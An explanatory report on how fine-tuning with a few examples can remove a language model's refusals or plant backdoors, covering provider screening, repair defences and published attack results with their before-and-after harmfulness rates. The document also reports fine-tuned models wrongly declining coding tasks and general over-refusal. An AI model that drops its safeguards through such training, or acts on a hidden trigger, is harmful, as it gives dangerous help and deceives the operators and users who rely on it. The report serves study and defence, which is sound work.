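# Attacks on language models through small sets of personalization examples

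## How a model is personalized from a few examples

Few-example personalization adapts a language model to a person or a task using a small set of examples, from one to a few hundred. Each example, or demonstration, pairs a request with the answer the model should learn to give. Companies use the technique to get a house style, a fixed report format or a chatbot with a particular manner, and several large providers sell it as a service. The same procedure can remove a model's tendency to decline dangerous requests, plant behaviour that stays hidden until some cue appears, or change the model's character in ways that appear on requests very unlike the examples. Attackers have reasons to make these changes on purpose, and an honest customer can make some of them by mistake.

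Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. In hosted fine-tuning, which Microsoft sells, the customer supplies the examples and the provider trains and runs the model. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide for business customers, includes a harmless sample file of ten general-knowledge questions, on topics such as the biggest ocean and the author of the *Odyssey*, each with a correct answer in a sarcastic tone. A customer uploads such a file, picks a model from a list and starts a training job. The job runs on Microsoft's machines for minutes to hours and produces an adapted model that the customer can use over the internet in the same way as the original. If the training has worked, the model also gives correct, sarcastic answers to questions that weren't in the file, such as one about the capital of Peru.

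### What the training changes

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that hold what it has learned and turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers set the weights in stages, the longest of which trains the model to predict a vast body of existing text. This leaves it good at continuing documents but unreliable at following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned such a model into an assistant through supervised training, followed by training on people's rankings of the model's outputs. The resulting InstructGPT models were more truthful and produced less toxic text, though they still made simple mistakes.

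Safety training uses the same tools. Developers show the model requests it should not fulfil, such as a request for help with building a weapon, and train it to decline them, a response called a refusal. A well-known side effect is over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. Wanting to reduce over-refusal is a legitimate reason for a business to adapt a model. Providers may also add separate filters to a model's inputs or outputs. But the refusals depend on the same weights as the model's grammar, factual knowledge and tone, so training that a customer orders to change the tone can also change the refusals.

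### Imitation, preference and adapters

The sarcastic file calls for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the answers in the examples. The software gives the model the question and the first part of the sample answer, reads off the probability that the model assigns to the token that really comes next, and turns that probability into a penalty, the loss. For a question $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

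$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

In the usual set-up, only the tokens of the answer count toward the loss. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one to which it gives 0.01 adds 4.6. If the question is who painted the Mona Lisa, the painter's name adds almost nothing to the loss, because the model would have written it anyway. The sneer around the name is improbable for a polite assistant, so it accounts for most of the loss. The software then calculates which direction would lower the loss for each weight it may change, moves the weight a small step that way, and goes through the file again. These steps mostly push the model toward whatever the ten answers share and the original model would not have done, which is a large part of why so little data can have a visible effect.

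It is also why the method can go wrong on small files. A model may improve for a while and then overfit, meaning it starts to memorize the examples instead of learning anything general from them. OpenAI lets customers deal with this by going back to versions of the model saved earlier in training, according to its guide *Supervised fine-tuning*.

Preference training adds information about what to avoid. Each example has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains that the model learns to generate preferred responses with higher probability and dispreferred ones with lower probability. Google recommends it for preferences that are hard to capture with a single correct answer. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), keeps a frozen copy of the starting model for reference. For each pair, the software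 measures how much the probability of each answer has changed relative to the copy, then adjusts the weights to widen the gap in favor of the preferred answer. Pairs that already have a wide gap have little further influence, and the comparison with the copy discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. Because training also makes the rejected answers less likely, a feature they all happen to share can become rarer in all the model's responses. Some providers also sell reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model writes its own answers and an automatic grader scores them.

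Any of these methods can adjust all the weights of a model, which is called full fine-tuning, or only a small set of extra weights. Microsoft trains only extra weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapters. Much of a language model consists of large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves such a matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with $W + BA$, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 weights, or about 0.4 percent as many. Microsoft describes LoRA as approximating the original matrix with a simpler one, but strictly, only the change to the matrix has the simpler form. Google Cloud notes that this kind of tuning adapts a model faster and with a smaller dataset than full fine-tuning does.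 Adapters are also easy to detach, so a provider can keep one copy of the large model and attach a different adapter for each customer.

The customer can also get a sarcastic assistant without fine-tuning, by pasting the ten sample answers into the prompt ahead of every question. This is called few-shot prompting. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that language models pick up patterns from examples in the prompt with no update to their weights. The effect lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt. Fine-tuning makes the change persist for every request, including those from users who have never seen the examples. Microsoft presents this as an advantage because shorter prompts cost less and a training file can hold more than a prompt can. It also means that reading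 a fine-tuned model's prompt reveals nothing about the examples used to train it.

### What a handful of examples can achieve

In the early 2020s, developers ordinarily fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples or more, which is far more than one person will write. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, tested whether fewer than ten would be enough. Their method, DITTO, gets more out of each demonstration by generating preference pairs, so the person doesn't have to label anything beyond the original examples. DITTO first runs a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations. The adapted model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DITTO treats the person's demonstration as better than every one of them. Training on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) produces a new version of the model,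 which writes new answers, and the cycle repeats, with answers from earlier versions ranked below answers from later ones.

The main experiment used the writing of 20 people, ten from a collection of emails and blog posts and ten from a collection of news articles, with seven training texts per person. The starting model was Mistral 7B, a small model with public weights. To score the methods, GPT-4 compared two generated texts with a genuine text by the author and chose the one that sounded more like the author. In a second experiment, 16 participants each wrote four demonstration emails, two for each of two tasks, and then compared outputs on two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. They made 320 comparisons in all. The table gives the percentage of head-to-head comparisons that each method won.

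| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 27.3 | 18.1 | – |
| Mistral 7B, examples in the prompt | 46.9 | 40.4 | – |
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, prompt written by the participant | – | – | 46.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |

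DITTO's average over the 20 authors was 77.09 percent. On the news articles, plain supervised fine-tuning on seven texts, without constructing any pairs, lifted a small model from near the bottom to second place. It beat GPT-4, a much stronger model that had the same seven texts in its prompt. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's earlier training on human preferences had fixed its style too firmly for a prompt to change. The results on the emails and blogs are less clear, since GPT-4 with examples beat plain fine-tuning there and DITTO's lead over GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

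Most of the benefit came from the first few demonstrations. Compared with using one demonstration, using three improved DITTO's win rate by 11.9 percent, and using seven improved it by 15.4 percent. Demonstrations were also a very compact form of feedback. One of the researchers labelled 500 preference pairs by hand, and a model trained on those pairs did not match DITTO with four demonstrations.

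GPT-4 as a judge tends to favour text that resembles its own, so the user study is an important check on its scores. But that study was small, and its participants were recruited on Twitter, many of them doctoral students who already knew how to prompt a model. The researchers tried only one model of one size. Both Mistral 7B and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so the results don't show how well the technique works today. Still, they show that fewer than ten examples can visibly change how a model writes.

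The models that Shaikh and colleagues adapted tended to lose abilities unrelated to the examples. When asked to write a program, the models often declined, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Nobody had trained them to say this, but the seven emails or news stories they were trained on did not present the writer as a programmer. Shaikh and colleagues solved the problem by switching the LoRA adapter off for general requests, which works if those requests can be identified reliably. In their ethics statement, they wrote that they expected the method to be especially useful for undoing a model's alignment.

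Providers give more conservative figures for how much data a customer needs. OpenAI reports improvements from 50 to 100 examples and suggests starting with 50. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. Microsoft's service accepts ten examples, but the company tells customers that ten are too few to influence responses noticeably and that hundreds or thousands are best. This is reasonable advice for a business, although it is hard to reconcile with the results for seven examples if read as a general statement about what ten can do to a model. A customer who wants an assistant to apply the firm's returns policy correctly in every unusual case needs examples of those cases, because the original model cannot do this. The original model can already write sarcastically or in a particular journalist's rhythm, so training only has to make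 that style the default. Complying with a request that the model normally refuses may be closer to adopting sarcasm than to learning the returns policy. If so, advice about how many examples improve a product is a poor guide to how many are needed to make the model comply with such requests.

### Who offers hosted fine-tuning

During 2026 the large providers moved in opposite directions. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* schedule, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to do so on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the underlying model. OpenAI plans to shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini on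 October 23, 2026.

Google made supervised fine-tuning generally available for three Gemini 3 models on October 19, 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. AWS offers fine-tuning for models from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta (*Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*), and Amazon's Nova models can also be trained with reinforcement fine-tuning (*Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*). *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) has the most precise list of OpenAI models open to preference training. It reports that four models could be trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) in April 2026, with a minimum of ten examples.

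| Provider | Models | Methods | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, existing customers only | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano for DPO (April 2026) | Supervised, DPO, reinforcement | Minimum 10 |
| Microsoft (May 2026) | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini; GPT-5 in private preview; Ministral 3B, Qwen 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b in public preview | Supervised for most; DPO for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family; reinforcement for o4-mini and GPT-5 | Minimum 10 |
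| Google Cloud (November 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash for supervised training | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | At least 100 to 500 recommended |
| AWS (July 2026) | Amazon Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 | Fine-tuning; reinforcement for some Nova models | No minimum in the guide |

The ten-example minimum remains after OpenAI's departure, since Microsoft's service had the same minimum in May 2026 and offered many of the same OpenAI models. No minimum applies to someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and trains it on a private machine. The more important limit may be which models customers can fine-tune. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, and Google's autumn announcements extend supervised fine-tuning to the Gemini 3 Flash models but not to the newer Gemini 4 models.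 For now, a customer who breaks a hosted model's safeguards is usually working with a less capable model than the best one the same company sells.

### Attackers, outsiders and accidents

The terms for what can go wrong come from computer security. Data poisoning means placing examples in training data to make a model learn something its owner does not want. Clean data are examples the attacker has not altered. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. For example, a shopping assistant with a backdoor might compare products fairly unless a message contains a certain phrase, and then push a single brand. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks on machine learning, groups poisoning with harmful fine-tuning because in both the attacker uses data to corrupt a model.

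Researchers usually measure such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. Yoon and colleagues, for example, gave a model 300 harmful instructions, collected five responses to each, had another model judge which responses were harmful, and reported the average share. To interpret the rate, a reader needs the same model's rate before the training, since few models refuse everything. Rates from different studies can also differ for the same model if the instructions differ or one judge is stricter. For a backdoor, the rate on prompts without the trigger matters as well, because a model that misbehaves all the time has no backdoor, and its owner will notice the misbehaviour.

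The examples can cause harm in three situations, and evidence about one often doesn't apply to the others. In the simplest, the customer is the attacker, who chooses every example in the file, receives the adapted model and knows what it is for. A trigger would add little, because there is nobody on the customer's side to deceive. The main obstacle is whatever checks the provider runs on the uploaded data and the finished model.

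An outsider who corrupts an honest customer's data is in a weaker position. The outsider usually controls only a few of the examples, and the rest train the model towards the behaviour the customer wants. An experiment in which the attacker wrote all ten examples is therefore weak evidence of what an outsider could do with two in a hundred. The customer will probably also test the model before releasing it, so an outsider has much more need of a backdoor that doesn't show up in ordinary tests. Outsiders can get examples into the data because customers seldom write all of them themselves. OpenAI suggests historical and logged data as sources, and records of past conversations contain text that other people typed.

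A model can also be changed by accident, with no attacker involved. A firm trains it in good faith and gets a change it did not intend, as happened on a small scale when models trained on someone's emails stopped writing code. A provider that searches the uploaded files for signs of bad intent will find none. The firm has no particular reason to look for other changes once its tests show that the model writes in the house style.

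## Four views of the danger

Providers and researchers broadly agree that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They disagree about how much harm this causes in practice, and about whether it is better for providers to check customers' training files or to protect the model from whatever the files contain. Four positions are common, and several of the people cited below would accept parts of more than one.

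### Screening uploads and policing use

The obvious way to make a model help with weapons is to train it on examples of such help. Those examples look harmful, so software can flag them before training starts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a service that scans the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds material above a set severity. After training, the service simulates conversations with the adapted model, and Microsoft withholds the model if harmful replies are too frequent. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

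OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including harassment, propaganda and advice on committing illicit acts, and blocks a model that fails too often in any one of them. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), the company also continuously runs automated safety tests on these models and monitors how customers use them. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets a warning and, if the requests continue, loses access to the model, usually for seven days. OpenAI wrote this procedure for GPT-5 and later models, but the models it lists for supervised fine-tuning belong to the older GPT-4.1 family, and its commitments on fine-tuned models are more general.

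The case for this approach is that no single check has to be very good, because an attacker has to get a file past the scan, get the model past the tests, and then use the model without being noticed, all from an account the provider can close. Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models and sells fine-tuning, makes a similar point in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It considers hosted fine-tuning less risky than releasing the weights because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. Some evidence also suggests that checks improve as attacks become known. Yoon and colleagues report that OpenAI consistently blocked one previously published attack on its GPT-4.1 models, and that language models acting as auditors recognized several attacks that OpenAI's ordinary moderation filter missed.

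Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI gives a figure in these documents for how much abuse the checks stop, so the claim that they stop most of it rests on the assumption that most attackers are unsophisticated. That may well be true, but outsiders would find it hard to confirm. The categories also cover the content of a model's answers, but none tests for a hidden trigger or a general change of character.

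Stricter screening also harms honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer insists that a rejected file complied with every policy, and another complains of investing in a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later. OpenAI explained its decision to close the service in an email to developers, quoted by the software company Tessl, saying that newer models follow instructions well enough that fewer customers need fine-tuning. It has not blamed screening problems for the decision.

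### Why inspecting the data may not be enough

Screening a file works if a reader can tell from the examples what training on them will do. *Safety Risks Customizing Foundation Models Fine Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gave an early reason to doubt that a reader can. It reports that fine-tuning on examples that weren't explicitly harmful, and that moderation tools did not flag, weakened a model's safeguards. From a companion experiment, it concludes that fine-tuning had broadly removed the model's guardrails and added no new undesirable behaviour. If that is right, a file need not mention bombs to produce a model that explains how to build one, because the model picked up the relevant knowledge in its original training and the file only has to make it less likely to refuse.

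Yoon and colleagues extend the argument to the training objective, the quantity that the software is designed to raise or lower. Because preference training makes rejected answers less likely, the same sentence can push the weights in opposite directions, depending on its place in the file and the method the customer selects. A filter that checks the sentence for offensive content does not detect this difference.

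Yoon and colleagues doubt that a better data filter will solve the problem. They argue that preference data which an honest business might upload to reduce over-refusal can also weaken refusals of dangerous requests, so a provider can hardly treat such a file as evidence of bad intent without turning away legitimate customers. Even knowing the customer's intent wouldn't solve the problem, because the honest business's model would lose its refusals as well. They want audits that predict how an objective will change a model's behaviour. They don't propose to abandon inspection, and they regard filters on a model's outputs as a useful last line of defence.

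The rest of the training data can matter as much as the objective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own could plant a backdoor once clean examples of a similar kind were added. They suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast that lets the model connect the unwanted behaviour with the trigger. If so, a provider cannot clear a batch of examples by training a model on that batch alone and finding nothing wrong, because the same batch might have a different effect as part of a larger file. Clarke and colleagues call this a potential limitation of methods that audit or filter training data in isolation.

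Microsoft and OpenAI both test the finished model, and none of this is direct evidence against doing so. Asking the model dangerous questions should reveal a general loss of refusals. Yet Yoon and colleagues could use the OpenAI models they had adapted, which implies that OpenAI's tests had not blocked those models. A backdoor is harder to detect because any test that doesn't include the trigger will miss it.

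### Making safeguards last, or putting them back

If training couldn't do lasting damage to a model's safeguards, a provider would have much less need to judge its customers' files. The same protection would work against malicious customers, outsiders and honest mistakes, so the provider wouldn't have to work out which it was dealing with and could keep customization open to anyone.

One approach is to make the model or the training process more resistant to harmful examples. Huang, Hu and Liu's Vaccine prepares a model before any customer trains it, by exposing it to artificial disturbances like those that harmful training causes. Their later method, Lisa, mixes safety examples into the customer's training. Qi and colleagues limit how far training can change the first few tokens of an answer, where a model usually starts to help or decline. Peng and colleagues adjust training token by token,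 using a signal about which parts of an answer are safe.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) find these methods too weak or their drawbacks too great. They argue that some make the model worse at the customer's task, while others need a lot of extra data or computing time. They favour repairing the model after the customer's training, by briefly training it on as little as one example of a proper refusal. They report that this restores the original safeguards and keeps the customer's improvements. They explain the result by the geometry of the weights: the adjustments that restore refusals lie along a few directions, nearly opposite to those of harmful training. This would help explain why so little data can remove or restore a model's safeguards.

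Zhang and colleagues also give a reason for providers to take on the work. The company that hosts an adapted model runs it on its own machines and delivers every answer, so Zhang and colleagues hold the company directly responsible for the model's safety and possibly legally liable. The host is also well placed to insist on repair, because the customer never has access to the weights.

The approach is limited, however, because someone who downloads a model and trains it privately can skip the repair. A resistant model would still offer some protection there, but Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for the open-weight models of Meta, DeepSeek or Google. Repair also has to restore only the right refusals, since bringing back all of them would undo the work of a customer who had legitimately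 reduced over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues leave for future work principled defences against attackers who adapt to the repair, which is a large omission if the aim is to let anyone upload anything.

### Doubts about how much danger is added

Even if refusals are easy to remove, an attacker may gain little by removing them. Thinking Machines tested this by training versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small, its own open-weight models, to comply with harmful requests. It reports that these versions gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, and remained comparable to open-weight models that were already available. Thinking Machines concludes that refusals can't count as a durable safeguard once the weights are public, and that the decision to release a model should depend on what it can do without them.

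The same reasoning applies to hosted models, because a person who wants a compliant model can download one and train it with no provider watching. An attack on a hosted model adds danger only if that model is more useful for harm than the best model the attacker could have altered privately, and only to the extent that it is. Customers can often fine-tune only older or smaller hosted models, which may be only slightly more useful for harm than the private alternative, or even less useful.

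Thinking Machines stops short of that view, saying that fine-tuning access creates more potential for misuse than ordinary access to a model, and that the balance will change as its models approach the frontier. It has a commercial interest in both open weights and fine-tuning, so its finding about its own models deserves outside confirmation. The argument is strongest for weaker models and has little bearing on a company that might one day open its most capable system to customization.

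Another reason for calm is that a malicious customer of a hosted service mostly changes a private copy of the model. The attacker gains a tool for doing harm, but the bad upload doesn't corrupt the assistant that everyone else uses. This is less reassuring when the customer puts the adapted model into a public product. It doesn't apply when an outsider tampers with an honest firm's data, because the firm and its users are then the victims.

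Finally, an attack demonstrated in research may not work in practice. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with small open-weight models and with data they had arranged for the purpose. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, state that they demonstrate no successful end-to-end attack, because they did not show that a backdoor planted early in a model's development survives realistic later training. They add that further training on clean data may eventually remove backdoors in some settings. They still take the danger seriously, arguing mainly that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the training data grows while the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs barely changes.

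Their caveat is also less reassuring for personalization than for the early stages of training. A backdoor in the original training data has to survive everything the developer does afterwards. A customer's examples usually come last, so unless the provider adds a repair step, there is no later training that might remove their effect. The complaint about small models also doesn't apply to Yoon and colleagues, who adapted OpenAI's commercial models through its ordinary service, although those models are now old.

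Researchers at Microsoft take a middle position. They believe safety training is more fragile after adaptation than many teams assume, but say it meaningfully reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments. They advise teams that adapt a model to test its safety as well as its abilities.

### The questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement is about facts that experiments can settle, at least for particular models.

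| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Can about ten examples remove the refusals of the best models that customers can fine-tune? | The danger is harder to dismiss, and even the smallest files need attention | The danger of small files is overstated |
| Does harmless data often weaken refusals of dangerous requests? | Inspecting content is not enough | Screening has a good chance, because dangerous files will usually look dangerous |
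| Can narrow examples change a model's general character? | Inspection is not enough, and tests limited to a few kinds of harm may miss the change | Screening and ordinary safety tests cover most of the problem |
| Does clean data reliably weaken poisoned examples? | The danger from outsiders is overstated, because a customer's own data offers protection | Providers cannot judge examples apart from the rest of the file |
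| Can outsiders easily get examples into an honest customer's data? | The argument about private copies loses much of its force | The danger is mostly limited to malicious customers and accidents, which favours the sceptics |
| Can an auditor pick out dangerous files without rejecting many honest ones? | Screening works | Providers have to rely on protecting or repairing the model |
| Do resistant training and repair hold up against attackers who expect them? | Customization can stay open | Providers still need to screen files and restrict access |
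| Does an altered hosted model help an attacker more than an altered open-weight model would? | Hosted fine-tuning adds real danger | The added danger is overstated |

If repair works against a determined attacker, a provider can apply it to every adapted model, and it matters much less whether an auditor can recognize a dangerous file. The comparison with open-weight models can never be settled permanently, because each new release on either side can change the answer.

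## How few examples are enough to remove refusals

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers in August 2023. By October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues had used the service to remove most of the model's refusals with ten examples, for less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with 1.8 percent of their forbidden test requests before the training and 88.8 percent afterwards. Much of the later research has followed up on this result by trying stronger models and even less data.

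### The ten-example result

Qi and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to two models. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service and ran the training themselves for Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. They used three kinds of data with both models. The openly harmful data paired dangerous requests with answers that fulfilled them. The identity-changing data contained nothing toxic but gave the model a new persona that puts obedience first. The ordinary data came from public collections of everyday instructions, like those an honest business might use.

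Qi and colleagues tested the models on 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibits, and made sure that none appeared in the harmful training data. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate in the table is the percentage of answers that got a 5. The starting rates differ because each kind of data came with its own standing instructions to the model, but they kept those instructions the same before and after training.

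| Training data | Number of examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 10 | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| Openly harmful | 50 | 1.8 → 87.0 | 0.3 → 80.3 |
| Openly harmful | 100 | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| Identity-changing (highest rate reached) | 10 | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 72.1 |
| Ordinary (Alpaca) | About 50,000 | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
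| Ordinary (Dolly) | About 15,000 | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

A hundred harmful examples weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals hardly more than ten did. Ten had somewhat less effect on Llama 2, but fifty were enough for the full effect. The identity-changing data are in some ways more worrying, since ten examples with no offensive words weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals about as much as ten openly harmful ones.

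The ordinary data had a weaker effect and took thousands of examples to produce it. Those two rows are evidence of what can happen when a firm trains a model on a large general dataset in good faith, but they don't show that ten ordinary examples would have the same effect. In both models, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others. Qi and colleagues suspect that the original safety training may have covered those subjects less well, but they did not establish the cause.

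### Other results from 2023

Two other groups published similar findings that autumn, using more training examples. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, trained eight open-weight models from five organizations on 100 harmful examples, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as part of a safety-testing project with the company.

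| Study | Model | Number of examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 50 | 0 | 93.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 | 0 | 99.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Seven other models | 100 | 0 to 25.5 | 98.0 to 99.5 |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | 6.8 | 94.9 |

Yang and colleagues tested their models on illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three subjects they had kept out of the training data, so the models cannot have just memorized the answers. All the training examples were in English, yet the altered Llama-2-13B-Chat also complied with 98.5 percent of the same questions in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French. Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make that model safe.

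On Zhan and colleagues' test, GPT-4 was no harder to corrupt than less capable models, though they had chosen it partly because one might expect the most capable model to be more resistant. They put the total cost at under $245, most of it for writing the requests. In a follow-up, about 30 examples also brought the rate close to 100 percent, but more of the answers were only partly harmful, meaning that the model answered while advising the user against the act. When the researchers tried 16 harder requests, the altered GPT-4 answered ten directly and refused the other six until they had worked on it over several turns of conversation. The original GPT-4 kept refusing under the same approach.

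Neither group found much loss of ordinary ability. GPT-4 went from 82.0 to 81.3 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 37 to 35 percent on school mathematics problems. The eight open-weight models' average scores on six ability tests barely changed. This matters because an attacker has little use for a model that will answer anything but has lost much of its ability.

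### Microsoft's single-prompt study

In February 2026, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *GRP-Obliteration* that they needed only one prompt to weaken the safety training of 15 open-weight models. The prompt was a comparatively mild request that mentioned no violence, illegal activity or sexual content, and it came without a sample answer. The models had 7 to 20 billion weights each and belonged to six families: OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Mistral's Ministral, Alibaba's Qwen, and smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1.

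The researchers measured the change on five standard collections of harmful requests, each with an automated judge. The table gives the average scores over the 15 models, calculated from each model's published results, and the scores of gpt-oss-20b, which was initially among the models that refused most often.

| Test | Judge | 15 models, before and after | gpt-oss-20b, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
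| Sorry-Bench | A Mistral 7B model trained for the purpose | 43 → 92 | 13 → 93 |
| AdvBench | LlamaGuard-3 | 12 → 89 | 0 → 94 |
| HarmBench | LlamaGuard-3 | 25 → 90 | 0 → 96 |
| JailbreakBench | LlamaGuard-3 | 17 → 86 | 0 → 91 |
| StrongREJECT | A model trained for the purpose | 14 → 59 | 0 → 46 |

Sorry-Bench sorts its requests into fine-grained categories, from terrorism to bad medical advice. After the training, gpt-oss-20b complied with at least 60 percent of the requests in each of the 44 categories that Russinovich and colleagues report, although the training prompt belonged to only one.

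Russinovich and colleagues say that the method largely preserves a model's usefulness. This is a fair description of training on a larger set of prompts, where the average score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about things like format, fell only from 62 to 60. With a single prompt, the results were more mixed. The average MMLU score rose slightly, from 66 to 68, but the average IFEval score fell to 54. Some models lost much more than others. The DeepSeek model based on Llama 8B dropped from 59 to 25 on IFEval, and Qwen3-14B dropped from 92 to 71 on school mathematics, while Gemma 2 9B lost almost nothing on either. It seems that an attacker with very little data can still remove the refusals, and that extra data mostly helps preserve the model's usefulness. The partly harmful answers that GPT-4 gave after 30 examples are consistent with this.

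The team also tried the method on a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator, with added safety training, using 200 sexual prompts. On other sexual prompts, the share of harmful images rose from 56 percent to nearly 90 percent, with little change in general image quality. Microsoft reports that ten prompts were also enough to weaken the safety training. The effect on violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a language model already has the knowledge its safety training suppresses, whereas an image model may never have learned to produce some of the images its safety training suppresses. This model's safeguards were also weak to begin with, as the starting rate of 56 percent shows.

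### Examples and training steps

The example counts in these studies, which range from 340 down to 100, ten and one, aren't directly comparable, because the size of the file only partly determines how many updates the weights receive. If the software goes through $n$ examples $E$ times and handles $B$ of them in each update, the model receives about $nE/B$ updates. A provider therefore can't limit the amount of training by capping the number of examples alone.

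In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the effect of the same ten identity-changing examples depended heavily on the length of training. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached a harmfulness rate of 7.3 percent after a short run, 49.1 percent after a longer one and 87.3 percent after the longest. Anyone who had stopped early could have concluded that ten such examples were almost harmless. More training didn't always increase the damage, though, as Llama 2 peaked at 72.1 percent on the same data and then fell to 68.2. With the ten openly harmful examples, Llama 2 went from 0.3 to 50 percent after just five updates.

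Microsoft's count of one is even less comparable to the earlier count of ten. Its method is a kind of reinforcement fine-tuning in which the model writes its own training material, so a single prompt can produce a lot of it. The drop from ten to one therefore doesn't show that models became ten times as fragile between 2023 and 2026. But newer open-weight models, including several released since 2025, still seem unable to withstand this kind of training.

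### How far to trust an attack success rate

Most attack success rates are measured by automated judges, which disagree with one another. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several of them with the majority votes of human reviewers on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught about 97% of the answers that the reviewers considered harmful, but also flagged some harmless ones. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. The same set of answers could therefore produce a very low or a high attack success rate, depending on the judge.

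The style of an answer also affects a judge's verdict. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing style alone could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points. Personalization training is often meant only to change a model's style, so a before-and-after comparison with one judge may pick up some of that change along with the change in safety.

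Judges also err in the other direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including LlamaGuard-3, which supplied three of Microsoft's five scores, against 6,642 human labels. On average, they did only slightly better than chance. But the answers were hard to judge, because they came from attacks that manipulate the prompt, which often produce garbled text, and because another automated judge had already counted all of them as successful attacks. A fine-tuned model usually answers in normal prose, which should be easier to judge.

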